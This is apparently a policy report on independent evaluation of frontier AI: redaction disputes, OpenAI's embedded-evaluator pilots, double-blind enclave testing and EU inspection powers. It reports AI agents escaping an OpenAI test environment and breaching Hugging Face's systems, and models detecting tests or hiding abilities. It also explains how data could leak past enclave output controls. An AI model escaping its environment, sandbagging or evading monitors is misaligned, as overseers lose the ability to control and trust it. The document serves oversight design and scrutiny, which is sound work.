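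The most serious gap is that no neutral person rules on redactions. METR sometimes came close to this role when it reviewed Anthropic's reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that METR received both the complete and the redacted drafts, so it could see what would be withheld from the public. By contrast, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February 2026 risk report, leaves open whether Anthropic was right to exclude non-public evidence. When Anthropic redacts METR's own findings, METR can't rule neutrally because it is a party to the dispute.

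A referee would have to weigh how much a passage would help a competitor against how much METR's conclusion depends on it. Anthropic knows more about the competitive harm and METR knows more about the passage's importance, but each has a reason to exaggerate. The referee would need enough technical knowledge to question both, a strict duty of secrecy and no financial interest in any developer. The EU's test for drug reports would be a good starting point. Anthropic would have to explain how publishing each passage would actually harm it. If the harm were real and the passage important, the referee could order a rounded figure or a delay instead of full publication or complete redaction.

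None of this requires a new law, since a developer could agree by contract to accept the referee's decisions. It would have to agree before the evaluators arrived, while neither side knew which findings it would want to publish or hide.

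## Outside assessors at OpenAI

In 2026, AI agents escaped from one of OpenAI's test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and the outsiders who investigated had to settle the terms of the investigation after the accident.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions that both sides had agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved in the breach, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. California's law on frontier models did not require OpenAI to report the breach, so the company was free to set the terms of the investigation.

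Six days was very little time, and the fixed questions left little room to follow up surprises. The logs show what the agents did, but running the model again under slightly different conditions might have shown why. OpenAI's own staff could have run the model in isolation on the investigators' instructions, even if OpenAI had a good reason to keep outsiders away from a model that had just attacked another company.

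Apollo Research tests whether models scheme against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Severe risks can appear while a developer uses a model internally, long before release, and they depend on the company's monitors and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo concluded that evaluators need the same access as employees.

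### From employee-like access to safety claims

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). His promise followed a similar pledge from Anthropic.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy institute GovAI, outlines what such a pledge could mean. Evaluators would work continuously at the developer, with access to its systems, staff and documents. They would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns. GovAI wanted them to start by examining how the developer monitors its AI agents, what security controls and permissions it applies to them, and whether its models are aligned, meaning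 that they do what the developer intends.

Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published a plan that took a different approach. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the plan starts from safety claims, which are specific statements about a model that evidence can test. A safety case combines several claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Different outside organisations would examine different parts of a safety case, according to their expertise. They would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

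An employee can read background material on a problem, overhear discussions and ask colleagues, while an evaluator testing a claim may get only the material that the developer considers relevant to it. Apollo Research wanted to combine the two approaches. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove developers' safety claims and report the results publicly. It warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

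### The four agreements

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside AI models). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What OpenAI said it could see | Main readers |
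|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints; relevant training data; test results; records of changes to training; monitoring systems | The public |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Checkpoints from that run; records of the model's attempts at tasks; monitoring records | The public |
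| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; their unedited reasoning; selected tests; many transcripts; safety case documents | The public and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Model internals | OpenAI's researchers |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward for doing well.)

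Apollo's team of six is to work inside OpenAI for four months. If they all work full time, that is about 500 person-days, compared with roughly 140 for METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic and at most 18 for the Hugging Face inquiry. Transluce's pilot is shorter. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives it six weeks from early December, or about 28 working days excluding holidays, still more than the 20 that Charnock and colleagues set as a minimum.

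OpenAI said that evaluators would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, depending on what each evaluation needed. But the lists for Apollo's first stage, METR's alignment assessment and Transluce's pilot do not include source code. The training material in METR's and Transluce's lists consists of records of what models did during training. Apollo's list includes "relevant training data", which could mean anything from a few files to most of what the model learned from.

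METR has the most freedom to follow a lead. Within the chosen run, it can set its own priorities and change its searches and experiments as it learns more. Anyone inside the company can check that the run is "the largest to date", and this criterion prevented OpenAI from offering a small run that it already knew to be harmless. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second project to test whether the company's monitors catch misbehaviour, which would follow an earlier exercise in which METR stress-tested those monitors.

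Goodfire provides a useful but different kind of service. Its researchers will mainly help OpenAI's staff make models safer, and will publish some of what they learn. A company that is good at finding faults in a model may not be the right one to tell the public about them. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

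Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and office space. OpenAI approves each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Any evaluator could easily adopt this rule, since a list of refusals rarely reveals a secret.

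The most damaging restriction in the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test environment, and Apollo argued for embedding evaluators because serious risks can arise before release. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed deception in an unreleased model, the board committee would learn of it but the public would not. Delaying publication until the model's release would protect most of the same secrets.

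### What Apollo may publish

Apollo plans two reports. The first will cover whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. The second will cover whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it.

Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes from Apollo Research, OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and how far readers can still judge them, and may list the questions it couldn't assess. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats OpenAI's consent to them as essential.

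The ban on redacting findings because they are unfavourable is an improvement, but it depends on motive, which is hard to prove. An embarrassing test result is usually also confidential, so OpenAI could remove it for that permitted reason, and Apollo would have trouble showing that the real reason was embarrassment. The EU's test for drug reports would be easier to apply because it is based on the harm publication would do.

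Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

This rule is defensible because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But OpenAI learns from a request for confirmation what someone said, and in a small team that may be enough to identify the person. For example, a researcher might mention that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, which perhaps only four people knew. Google's technical committee faced a similar problem with complaints from competitors.

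Employees who want to approach Apollo on their own initiative face another obstacle. OpenAI approves a list of staff who may talk to the evaluators. According to NPR, if anyone else contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI points out that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. This helps an evaluator who knows whom to ask for, but does little for an employee with a problem the evaluator hasn't heard of.

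### The dismissed researchers

OpenAI's staff also had a recent reason to be careful about talking to outsiders. In October the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face inquiry, and Balesni had also worked on the inquiry.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny that they dealt with outside organisations in ways their jobs didn't allow. They write that the inquiry was unprecedented, that OpenAI was making its internal rules as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules as they stood. They considered close contact with the investigators necessary to build trust.

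Balesni had been working with people at other companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning readable. He says board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she had asked for that access to be removed, then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story to The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

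Much of this is impossible to judge from outside. A company is entitled to dismiss someone who gives away secrets, and the letter is the researchers' own account. But if rules are changing during an inquiry, an employee can't easily tell which answers to an investigator are safe. In the letter, the researchers ask OpenAI to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A written rule protecting good-faith answers to approved evaluators would also make interviews more informative, without exposing the company's real secrets.

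Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to end its work with METR or give evaluators much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was among the four organisations in November. The argument over reduced access began as soon as OpenAI announced the agreements.

Personal ties between evaluators and developers can be close. Balesni, for example, was a founding member of Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI. Apollo excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, but that rule would not cover friendships with former colleagues. Such friendships can make interviews franker, though they can also make criticism awkward. OpenAI's protocols have sections on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods.

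### The dispute over access

Critics judged the agreements against Altman's pledge rather than against the access evaluators had received before. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

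OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside evaluators, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they mattered most for testing important safety claims. Starting with a pilot may be sensible when a company is trying something new, and Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027.

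Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it and the partners are credible. But he agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the September pledge. He hopes the pilots will lead to the access Altman described.

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company had intended to give. Chen was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was less than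 OpenAI had announced in November and too little to assess Apollo's claims.

Both sides may be describing the same offer. Chen spoke of initial access, so OpenAI may have meant to start with one part of one model and add more later. Apollo had a four-month pilot to test four claims and couldn't plan around access that might come later. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

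The announcement left room for this dispute because OpenAI promised "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" training data without saying who would choose them. Apollo Research writes elsewhere that an assessment of a training run can examine intermediate checkpoints, the tasks and reward signals used in training, the datasets, and how the developer responded to warning signs. OpenAI's list for Apollo includes several of these but not reward signals, which are probably the most direct evidence of whether training encouraged subversion.

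### Scoped access compared with older inspections

Economists in the European Commission's data room see only the data behind the calculation they came to check, and that is often enough. Limited access is likewise adequate for a model evaluation if the evaluator could find any evidence that would prove the claim wrong.

Apollo's four claims differ a great deal by this standard. An evaluator who examines one part of one model's training could find an incentive to subvert control in that part. That evidence could not support the claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use, because the claim covers every model the staff have used and everything they did with it. If five attempts are scattered at random through the company's internal logs, an evaluator who reads a random tenth of the logs has about a 41% chance of seeing at least one. If OpenAI chooses the tenth, nobody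 can calculate the chance, because it depends on how the company chose.

Apollo could disprove the claim by finding a single attempt, however little it had seen, but finding none would be much weaker evidence. Apollo's right to explain the limits of its assessment is therefore most valuable when the result is reassuring, because OpenAI then has the most reason to quote the result without the qualifications.

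Older arrangements usually leave at least one of the main choices to someone other than the company under inspection.

| | Who chooses the inspectors | Who chooses the questions | Who chooses the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA review of a drug | The FDA | The FDA | The FDA, which can ask for more and refuse approval |
| Google's technical committee | The government and Google each choose some members, who choose the rest | The committee, within the court's judgment | The committee |
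| Reanalysis of Study 329 | The researchers volunteered | The researchers, with GSK's approval of their plan | GSK, though a legal settlement had already made the study report public |
| OpenAI's pilots | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff | OpenAI and the evaluator, by agreement | OpenAI |

Google's committee comes closest to what Altman promised. Google accepted it only under a judge's order, but that order shows that a large technology company can, at least formally, give outsiders employee-level access.

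OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce has a safeguard that METR's assessment at Anthropic lacked. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to company executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or directly to the committee. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete report. Its role resembles that of the European Commission's Hearing Officer, but no court reviews its decisions, so an evaluator that disagrees with the committee can only complain in public or leave.

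A committee within OpenAI's structure could still do more than it has so far been required to do. It could approve the list of models, logs and people for each claim before an evaluation starts, and rule within a few days when the evaluator and the company disagree. Speed is important because each week that Apollo and OpenAI spend arguing over access could use up about 6% of a four-month pilot. If OpenAI then refused to provide the material needed to test a claim, the committee could require the company to stop citing Apollo's work in support of that claim.

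## Evaluation inside secure enclaves

Evaluators who work on a developer's equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, have to trust the developer's administrators not to read their tests. A secure enclave removes much of the need for that trust, because the chip encrypts the enclave's memory so the people who run the computer can't read it. A developer can put its model into an enclave, an evaluator can put in its tests, and neither sees the other's material.

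*TRUCE* (2024), an early proposal for testing models on secret questions, considered using either enclaves or a trusted third party. Enclaves are attractive because neutral hosts for frontier models are hard to find.

### A data room without a host

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure designed for testing a Google model. In simplified form it works like this:

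1. One side rents a computer with an enclave, usually from a cloud company, and starts it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other privileges.
2. As the enclave starts, the computer calculates a hash of each layer of software. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the original. The chip signs the hashes with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into it. This signed statement is the attestation.
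3. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. If the software is open source, anyone can rebuild it and see whether the hashes match. Each side's request also contains a new random number, which the attestation must repeat, so nobody can pass off an old one.
4. The developer encrypts its weights and sends them to the enclave, along with the code that runs the model. The evaluator does the same with its test questions and grading code.
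5. Each side reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whomever the two sides agreed on. It then shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

The two sides can exchange mock versions of the model and the test before step 4, so that their programs work together when the real model and test arrive.

Both sides still have to trust the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer. Trask and colleagues explain that the two could break the secrecy by colluding. The manufacturer also keeps the lowest layers of the chip's software closed, so outsiders can't rebuild them. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in enclave hardware, so a developer with a very valuable model will want to guard the computer as well.

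The enclave can replace the staff who take visitors' phones at the European Commission's data room, but not the official who reads the advisers' report before it leaves. It only applies the rule on results that the two sides wrote beforehand, so it will release a secret if that rule allows it.

### When both sides bring secret code

Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They can agree on a short program that compares two numbers, check that an enclave is running it, and send it their balances. This works because the program contains no secrets, so both can read all of it.

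In an AI evaluation, the programs can be secret too. The code that runs a model may reveal the model's design, and the evaluator's grading code may reveal what counts as a failure. But an evaluator who approves code without reading it can't be sure that it won't send the test questions to the developer.

Even the most secret program consists of ordinary small operations, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers. The proposed solution therefore lets the developer black out parts of its code if those parts use only operations on an agreed list. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave or save it where it could leave later. A program called syft-restrict checks the hidden parts against the list. The evaluator doesn't learn what the hidden code does, but knows that it can't send the questions anywhere. An evaluator can hide parts of its grading code in the same way.

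The list blocks other ways for information to leave the enclave, but information can still leak through the agreed result. For example, hidden grading code could store a few of the model's weights in the last decimal places of a score. A developer therefore also needs to limit the size and format of the results.

### The Gemini pilot

In the summer of 2026, two outside bodies used this approach to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model that was then about a year old. They were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit run by Miles Brundage, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The tests ran in Google's cloud, and PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined, handled the uploads and approvals.

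AVERI's questions came from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and no model had ever processed them. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

Unreleased questions matter because models often train on published ones. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 31 models that, by their reading, found strong evidence of leaked test material in about half. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer who knew the questions could also cheat by training a model to hide an ability, or to behave safely, on those questions alone.

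| | Could see | Could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Google | The evaluators' code, apart from any hidden parts; a confidential report from AVERI | The prompts and the model's answers |
| AVERI | Its prompts, the answers and the code that Google revealed | The weights and Google's proprietary code |
| Singapore's institute | Its own prompts and the answers | The weights |
| The public | A description of the method | Any score |

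AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and graded them. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI's report to Google was mostly qualitative, with some small-scale figures. The pilot therefore gave the public evidence that the method works, but none about how safe the model is.

Trask and colleagues don't say what the tests cost or how long they took. They put the extra computing at less than 5%, but that figure comes from the chip maker NVIDIA, not the pilot. They name legal agreements and code review as the main burden. MINT Research adds that AVERI took no payment for the work. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers but accepts free use of their models.

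OpenMined had tried a similar arrangement in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. That trial used GPT-2, whose weights had been public for years, and five questions from a public biology collection. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) calls the trial a success because each side could approve or refuse every computation. The paper gives a running time of under two hours, while MINT Research reports that transferring the material and running the test took just over a minute.

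In the 2024 trial, nobody had anything to lose if the enclave leaked. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the use of real secrets as the milestone that the earlier trial had missed. In the new evaluation, Google's lawyers and security staff had to accept the risk to a commercial model, and MLCommons had to risk questions that would lose much of their value if they leaked.

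The pilot fell short of its design in three ways. Running Gemini entirely on open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI had to accept some Google code that it could neither read nor check against a list. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build uses private signing keys. Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

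Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and helped vouch for its own conduct. An enclave is most convincing when the cloud company has no reason to look inside, but here the evaluators wanted to hide their questions from that company. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". There is no sign that Google saw them, but "cannot" is a little stronger than the set-up justifies. Running the evaluation on another company's cloud would make the claim more convincing, though Google would then have to send its encrypted weights to a competitor.

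The arrangement also did more for the evaluators than for Google. Google could have kept its weights secret without an enclave, because they stay on its servers when customers use Gemini over the internet. Google gained a test that outsiders have more reason to believe. Developers need enclaves more when evaluators want to look inside the model.

### Which model was in the enclave

The attestation showed AVERI which software the enclave was running, at least for the parts AVERI could check, but not whether the weights were the ones Google's customers use. A developer could load a more cautious version of its model, and every signature would still be valid.

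*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) says that an enclave lets auditors know they are testing the correct weights. This is true only if someone has already recorded the hash of the correct weights. A developer could publish that hash when it releases a model, and the enclave could confirm that the tested copy matches. The developer would then have to show that its public servers run the same weights. Even if they do, the public product can behave differently from the tested model if its safety filters or instructions are different.

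Cryptographic proofs could help show which model produced an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to one model and later prove that a given answer came from it. The proof is a zkSNARK, a short piece of data that anyone can check without repeating the computation or seeing the secret numbers behind it. Checking the proof would reveal whether the company had quietly replaced an expensive model with a cheaper one.

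The drawback is the cost. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times, so an evaluation that needed one hour of computing would need about three or four days of it with a proof for every answer. Checking a sample would be much cheaper. Suppose a developer gives an evaluator 10,000 answers and secretly uses another model for 5% of them. If the evaluator then picks 60 answers at random and demands proofs, the chance of catching at least one substitution is

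$$1-0.95^{60}\approx 95\%$$

Even at 95 times the cost per answer, 60 proofs would add only 57% to the cost of the whole evaluation.

A proof of this kind doesn't show whether the model is safe. It also doesn't hide the evaluator's question, because the company has to process it to answer. The proof covers only the answers that someone checks, so it would link the tested model to the deployed one only if ordinary users, or inspectors posing as them, also demanded proofs against the same commitment.

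### Looking inside the model

The Gemini pilot was still black-box testing, since AVERI sent prompts and read answers. Apollo Research (2026) argues that such testing is becoming less reliable because models increasingly detect when they are being tested, sometimes with no sign of this in their written reasoning. Apollo wants evaluators to have white-box access, including the ability to steer a model by changing its activations while it runs. For example, an evaluator could weaken the activation pattern associated with detecting a test and see whether the model behaves worse.

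Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed an enclave for this purpose. Evaluators could record activations, steer the model, and see how each part of a prompt affects the answer. In models that divide their work among specialised parts, called experts, they could also see which experts handled a prompt. Controls would restrict and monitor what evaluators took out of the enclave.

Pour Demain tried the tools on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, using eight graphics processors. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the enclave, report that running inside it took about 33% longer with the tools and about 7% longer without them. In their more detailed timings, the tools slowed the model much more than the enclave did. A task that took 0.445 seconds without either took 1.567 seconds with the tools and 2.168 seconds with both.

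A graphics processor usually replays a recorded series of instructions for each piece of text it generates. The tools need to copy out activations as each layer runs, which the recording doesn't allow. The main processor therefore has to send hundreds of instructions one by one, and the enclave encrypts the traffic between the two processors. McCann-Sayles and Verma think engineers could recover some of the lost time by switching off the recording only for the layers an evaluator wants to see. Until then, an evaluator should ask for nearly five times the computing that the same prompts normally need.

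The trial used a much larger model than the Gemini pilot, which ran on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each would need at least 13 such processors to hold its weights. But the trial put no commercial secret at risk, because GLM-5.1's weights are public. Testing closed models of that size would need several enclaves working together over encrypted connections, which Trask and colleagues name as their next step.

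*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes a standard interface between evaluators and models. Evaluators would receive measurements from inside the model but never the weights, and a controlled exit would limit what they could extract. The paper offers three ways to divide control of the system, so that more developers might find one acceptable. According to the paper, enclaves are ready for use, but someone still has to build and test the interface. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise notes a gap between the secure systems that are possible and those in use.

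A standard interface would help with the main practical difficulty of enclaves: both sides must approve the code before it runs. Approval is easy for a fixed list of questions but much harder for research in which each result suggests the next experiment. If a developer takes two working days to review each new program, an evaluator gets at most 10 rounds in 20 working days, even if every program runs instantly. With an interface, the developer could approve the permitted operations once and let the evaluator combine them freely.

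An evaluator then couldn't use a technique that nobody had thought to put on the list of operations, and a developer could leave off whatever seemed most likely to embarrass it. The operations that McCann-Sayles and Verma mention, for instance, don't include retraining. An agreement could let evaluators propose new operations and require an answer within a day or two.

### Remote queries on training data

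Evaluators can also send a program to the training data and get back only the results. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a demonstration with EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab. EleutherAI hosted more than 200,000 documents, most of them ordinary web pages, and added biology texts from the UK's AI Safety Institute. The evaluator wanted to know whether the collection contained information about three fairly harmless biological agents, which stood in for dangerous ones.

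The evaluator received mock data with the same structure as the real documents, wrote a search program and tested it on the mock data. EleutherAI reviewed the program, ran it on the real documents and inspected the results. It released a summary, but none of the documents.

The program used a simple method called TF-IDF, which looks for words that are common in one document but rare in the rest. In its basic form, it gives a word the score

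$$f\,\log\frac{N}{n}$$

where $f$ is how often the word occurs in the document, $N$ is the number of documents and $n$ is the number that contain the word.

| Search term | Flagged documents that were relevant | Relevant documents that the search found |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |
| "influenza" | 21% | 57% |

OpenMined thinks "subtilis" did best because people write it in fewer ways. "RSV" probably did worse because it has other meanings, such as the Revised Standard Version of the Bible. A search that accounts for context would do better, but OpenMined chose a crude one because it was testing the procedure.

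With these error rates, a search of a full training set would return many irrelevant documents. The search for "RSV" flagged 0.03% of the documents. At the same rates, it would flag 300,000 documents in a set of a billion, about 267,000 of them irrelevant. Reading that many one-page documents at the pace of the Study 329 reanalysts would take more than 11,000 hours. An evaluator would need to run a better classifier on the flagged documents before anyone read them.

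OpenMined could calculate how many relevant documents the search missed only because it knew which ones were relevant. Nobody would know that about a real developer's data, so OpenMined advises evaluators to first measure how well their search works on their own material. Evaluators could also ask the developer to add a few hundred marked documents to a copy of the data, then count how many the search finds.

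The evaluator had to trust EleutherAI to run the approved program on the promised data, which OpenMined describes as an unsolved problem. An enclave could prove that the right program ran, but not that the developer had trained its model on the documents in the enclave or that it hadn't removed the worst ones before the evaluation. A developer could make later removals detectable by recording a hash of the data before training and giving it to an outside body. Someone would still have to verify that the training run used that data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes processors that could verify claims about training, which would address the problem if developers installed them.

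### What a limit on outputs can protect

A developer can cap the amount of data that leaves an enclave, and the size of the secret determines how much the cap helps. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, or $10^{12}$ bytes. A page of text has about 3,000 characters, so a ten-page report takes up about 30,000 bytes. To carry out the weights, a thief would have to fill

$$\frac{10^{12}}{3\times10^{4}}\approx 33\text{ million}$$

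such reports. A valuable training method might fit in a paragraph.

With a daily cap of one megabyte, evaluators could still take out about 33 ten-page reports a day. Other material would take enormously varying amounts of time to remove.

| What leaves | Approximate size | Time at one megabyte a day |
|---|---|---|
| A paragraph about a training method | 1,000 bytes | A minute and a half |
| A ten-page report | 30,000 bytes | 43 minutes |
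| Activations from one layer, for 500,000 pieces of text | 16 gigabytes | 44 years |
| A trillion weights | 1 terabyte | 2,700 years |

The figure for activations assumes that the layer represents each piece of text, roughly a short word, with 16,000 two-byte numbers, so the activations for one piece take up slightly more space than a ten-page report. With 100 layers of that size, the same 500,000 pieces would produce 1.6 terabytes of activations, more than the model itself. Evaluators would have to analyse activations inside the enclave and take out only the conclusions. This would also spare the developer from checking files that nobody can read.

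The cap has to apply to all evaluators together, because a thousand accounts taking a megabyte a day each could extract a terabyte in under three years. A thief might also compress the weights to half their size or less, at some loss of quality. Neither problem weakens the cap much if the developer accounts for it. Distillation is harder to prevent, because the model's answers take up far less space than its weights. The risk is greatest when evaluators need large amounts of a model's unedited reasoning. According to MINT Research, Apollo Research suggests limiting how fast that material can leave and keeping it on machines the developer controls.

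A cap does almost nothing for know-how. Any limit that lets out a useful report also lets out a paragraph about training. Very small results can reveal a secret too. Suppose a developer wants to hide what share of its training data is computer code, and an evaluator may ask only yes-or-no questions. Each well-chosen question halves the range of possible answers, so ten of them narrow it to

$$\frac{100\%}{2^{10}}\approx 0.1\%$$

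of the whole. The ten answers together take up less than two bytes, so the developer would have to review the questions as well as limit the size of the answers.

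## Legal powers to inspect frontier models

Secure enclaves and evaluator contracts depend on the developer's consent. The European Union can now inspect a frontier model without that consent, and Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Reviews by the US federal and British governments are still voluntary.

AI inspectors need the same legal backing as drug inspectors, including penalties for officials who leak secrets and for companies that obstruct inspections. Employees and evaluators also need protection from developers that might punish them for speaking up. The EU comes closest to providing all of this.

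### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and sets extra duties for the most capable ones, which it calls models "with systemic risk". The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these rules. Its powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three steps:

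1. Under Article 91, the Office can require a developer to hand over technical documents, summaries of its training data and reports on its models.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do so.
3. Under Article 93, it can order the developer to obey the Act or reduce a risk. In an extreme case it can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

The Office can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the documents were insufficient, but it can evaluate one to investigate systemic risks without starting with documents, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, left these conditions unchanged, judging by the consolidated text of July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 92*.

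A developer that withholds documents, gives misleading answers or denies access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

Article 92 mentions access through software interfaces "or further appropriate technical means", including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific, and lets the European Commission ask for the weights, the computers that host the model, and the means to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. The Commission can ask for everything the developer's own employees can use, which is close to what the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators in September. The request must suit the purpose of the evaluation.

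The regulation also addresses two problems that outsiders have had when working on other people's machines. The Commission can set a minimum speed for the system, so a developer couldn't comply by offering something as slow as GSK's "periscope". It can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' work, as far as the evaluation needs this. Test questions are then protected by law instead of by an enclave's encryption. But the developer also uses those logs to catch thieves, and the evaluators have to trust that the logging is off. It would therefore be safer for both sides to keep the logs but seal them until an investigation.

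Inspecting a model with employee-level access may not show how it responds to the public. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but models answered supposed AI company employees more cautiously. Inspectors should therefore also test the model through accounts that look like those of ordinary customers.

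### The Commission's experts and their duty of secrecy

The Commission can choose experts from its scientific panel, from a standing list or through public procurement. It must consider whether the experts share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. A developer can object that an expert lacks the required skills or independence, but it can't veto the appointment. By contrast, OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team.

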